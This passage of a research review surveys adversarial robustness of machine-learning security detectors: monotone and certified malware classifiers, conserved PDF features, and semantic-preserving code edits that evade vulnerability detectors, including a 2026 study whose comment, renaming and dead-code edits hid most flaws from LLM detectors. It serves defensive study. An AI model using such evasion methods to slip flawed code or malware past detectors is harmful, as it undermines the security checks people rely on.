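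MalSets scored slightly higher than the ordinary version of the standard network, though the best earlier detector in the comparison reached 43.6. MalSets' advantage appeared once attackers were active. When an attacker modified every malicious app and the altered apps entered the monthly updates, MalSets stayed at 38.4, while the unrestricted version of its design fell from 48.1 to 36.7, or to 30.3 if the attacker kept modifying the app after it first passed as legitimate.

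MalSets uses a general-purpose text encoder from OpenAI, but the detector needed only some way to represent new text, not broad knowledge of what the text means. Its features are short pieces of text, such as the name of a permission, and 85% of the distinct features in the test period never appeared in the training year. MalSets can handle new features because it first passes each one through the encoder. When Herzog and colleagues tried three other encoders in the unrestricted version, F1 was between 48.1 and 49.1, no lower than with OpenAI's, even though one of the three only counts short sequences of characters and has learned nothing about language.

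### Features that malware can't do without

A monotone classifier has no guarantee against attackers who can delete content as well as add it. Tong, Li and colleagues studied such an attack on detectors of malicious PDF files in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017). An automated search inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a file, then runs each result in a sandbox to check that it is still harmful.

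Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it on its own would stop the malware from working. For example, a PDF that attacks through an embedded script has to contain the script. The detector SL2013 uses 6,087 features, only eight of which are conserved. When the team used a standard statistical method to select the eight most useful features, only three were conserved, because many features that help identify malware merely reflect an attacker's laziness, such as leaving out the author's name.

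A classifier that used only the eight conserved features withstood the search on all 100 test files. Even a rule that checked only whether the PDF contained JavaScript withstood it. Both are far too crude to use. The JavaScript rule raised false alarms on 4% of legitimate files and missed 14% of malicious ones, and the eight-feature classifier missed 11% at the same rate of false alarms.

Conserved features worked better as a limit on the attacker during adversarial training. The team trained the detectors on simulated attacks that changed features directly, first with no feature off limits and then with the conserved ones fixed. The table shows the share of test files on which the automated search failed, for SL2013 and its successor Hidost:

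| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 16% | 2% |
| Simulated attacks, any feature can change | 62% | 70% |
| Simulated attacks, conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |
| Attacks from the automated search itself | 96% | 98% |

Training on the automated search gave high scores against that search but did not reliably protect against other attacks. One attack, which only adds features, defeated most of these detectors every time. It never succeeded against detectors trained with conserved features fixed, even though their training had not included it. This result is unusually good, since the text classifiers and Go programs did poorly against new attacks. It is probably because the simulated attacker could make any change except the few that would break the malware, so the training covered many real attacks at once.

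Relying on conserved features alone is also risky because an attacker may be able to hide them. Tong and colleagues wrote an attack that hid the conserved features from a third detector by exploiting a bug in how it read files. The version that used only those features then caught nothing, while the version that used all the features, after training with the conserved ones fixed, still caught 98%.

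### When the attacker's moves can be listed

These defences all start from a list of what the attacker can do. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) turned this into a condition for robustness in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. Each change to a program shifts its features by a vector δ. If there are finitely many such vectors and the developer knows them all, a detector can be robust to any sequence of these changes, however long.

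For example, an attacker might replace one system function with an equivalent one. The count of the old function falls by one and the count of the new one rises by one, so neither count is monotone on its own, but their sum doesn't change. Gimenez and colleagues' detector, ERDALT, learns such combinations. Its first layer, L, is linear, and training forces L(δ) to have no negative entries for every known δ. After n changes, the output of the layer is

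$$L(x') = L(x)+L(\delta_1)+\dots+L(\delta_n)\;\ge\;L(x)$$

A monotone classifier on top of this layer can then never lower its score.

The list of features matters as much as the monotone rule. Gimenez and colleagues tested several Windows detectors with eight automated attacks on 200 malicious programs. On a standard set of several thousand features, a monotone network withstood all the attacks on 71.5% of the programs, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. Some of those features are proportions, which fall when an attacker adds other material, so the proof of robustness doesn't apply. ERDALT withstood the attacks on 96.0% of the programs. It learned which changes are possible from about a thousand examples of attacks, which may not include every possible change.

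Dropping features also worked. When the team removed every standard feature that an example attack had lowered, an ordinary random forest (a vote among many decision trees) withstood all the attacks. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random malicious program above a random legitimate one, was 95.2%. Adversarial training with all the features gave a higher AUC, 97.6%, but withstood the attacks on only about 95% of programs. Each attack had only 60 seconds, so these results are weaker evidence of robustness than a proof would be.

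Gimenez and colleagues also proved the converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one that works on transformed features. This follows easily because the transformed feature can be the detector's own answer. If no allowed change turns "malicious" into "benign", that answer can only change from 0 (benign) to 1 (malicious). The theorem shows that requiring detectors to be monotone in transformed features doesn't rule out any robust detector, but it doesn't help anyone find the right features.

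Other certified detectors limit the size of a change instead of its direction. Randomised smoothing runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of a file and takes a vote. If a small change can affect only a few votes, a large majority is certain to survive it. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) applies this to groups of features, removing some and adding noise to others, and works with any classifier. Gimenez and colleagues object that size limits make little sense for malware, because nobody looks at the contents of a program file. An attacker can therefore add as much as they like, without having to make the result look normal to a person, as they would with a photograph.

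### Source code that does the same thing in another way

Attacks on detectors of vulnerable source code are much harder to list. These detectors predict whether a function contains a security flaw. An attacker can try to hide a flaw by rewriting the function so that it looks different but behaves the same.

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested six detectors built on language models trained on code. They used 11 edits that don't affect what the code does, such as renaming a function, inserting a comment or adding code that never runs. For each edit, they tested the detectors on edited code after three kinds of training. The table shows the average change from the score on unedited code for two datasets:

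| Training code | Accuracy, CodeXGLUE | F1, VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | −2.5 points | −4.3 points |
| With the same edit | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
| With a different edit | −3.2 points | −5.9 points |

Training on one kind of edit gave no protection against another and, on average, made the loss worse. Training on a random mixture of the other edits recovered part of the loss, but less than training on the kind of edit being tested.

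The average losses look small, but Risse and Böhme applied each edit mechanically and didn't search for its most harmful version. Extra white space changed almost nothing, while adding and calling an unnecessary function lowered one detector's score by 18.1 points.

The team also tested whether the detectors recognised the flaws at all, by pairing about 13,000 vulnerable functions with their later repaired versions. The six detectors were right 43.4% of the time on average after normal training and 59.8% after training on such pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels are noisy, since only 68 of 100 "vulnerable" functions that the team checked by hand clearly had a flaw. Still, a detector that can't tell flawed code from its repaired version must be relying mostly on features other than the flaw, so making it insensitive to edits would make its wrong answers more consistent without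 correcting them.

Restricting the model works for some of these edits. If a developer deletes comments and replaces all names with standard ones before running the detector, changes to comments and names have no effect. Risse and Böhme acknowledge that this would handle several of their 11 edits. But a programmer can also get the same result with a different algorithm, and there is no complete list of ways to do that. No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave identically.

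A restricted model can be provably robust to all of the attacker's moves if the developer can list them. When the detector has to judge what something means, as with rewritten code or a reworded spam email, there may be no such list, and a feature that the developer removes for safety may be the one that reveals the flaw. Malware detectors partly share this problem, because their lists cover additions and simple substitutions but not a complete rewrite.

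### Small code detectors and large language models

Results from 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence that large language models handle unfamiliar code rewriting better than specialised detectors do, even though the language models are trained on far more code and can reason about what a function does.

The same model can look robust or fragile depending on the edits and the data. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), the most robust model was a small one, UniXcoder, which lost only 0.1% on average when the code was edited. The models in that study lost 15.8% on average under the hardest edit, which reverses the condition of an if-statement and swaps its branches to match. But in Risse and Böhme's test on CodeXGLUE, UniXcoder lost 4.3 points, the most of the six models they tested.

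Small models can also be very unstable. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) applied 16 edits to functions from the dataset behind CodeXGLUE and found that the answers of two small detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART, changed in 49% of cases. Risse and Böhme measured accuracy losses of about 2 points for the same detectors. The two studies used different edits. Accuracy can also fall much less than the number of changed answers suggests, because some changes correct earlier mistakes.

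Detection failed most severely in large models, under a much stronger attack. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) searched for edits that would make a model miss a flaw, using comments, renamed variables and code that never runs. These edits could hide more than 87% of the flaws that each model except GPT-5-mini had correctly detected. CodeAstra, a language model specialised for finding vulnerabilities, detected 3,454 flaws in the original code but only four of them under attack.

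GPT-5-mini's robustness is the best evidence in these studies that a more capable general model helps. The attacker couldn't see its weights and had to reuse edits developed against another model, which makes an attack weaker, but GPT-4o was not robust to the same kind of indirect attack. The GPT-5-mini result covers only one model from 2025, and it doesn't show whether the cause was broader knowledge, longer reasoning or something in its training. General models have become much stronger since then, so the result may also understate what current ones can do.

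Another option is to restrict what a large model sees. *LLMxCPG* (2025) extracts the parts of a program relevant to a possible flaw and gives only those to a language model. After four kinds of edit, its F1 rose by 2.1% on one dataset. On another, it caught more of the flaws but raised more false alarms. The test applied these edits to the extracted parts, so it measures how well the language model handles them, not whether the extraction step would have removed an attacker's changes.

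*A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that renaming, reordering and even reformatting code makes these models less accurate, which it suggests is because they don't truly understand the code. In *SoK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found cases where more accurate models were less robust, so high accuracy on unedited code is a poor guide to robustness.

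These figures can't settle whether large models are more robust than small ones, because the small models' mild losses mostly come from mechanical edits, while the large models' severe losses come from a search for harmful edits. A fair test would run the same search against both, and would include a small detector trained on many kinds of attack, with comments and names in its input already cleaned up. Until someone runs that test, the main argument for general models in code detection is that no one has a complete list of possible rewrites. That explains why restricting a model can fail, but not why a general model would succeed.
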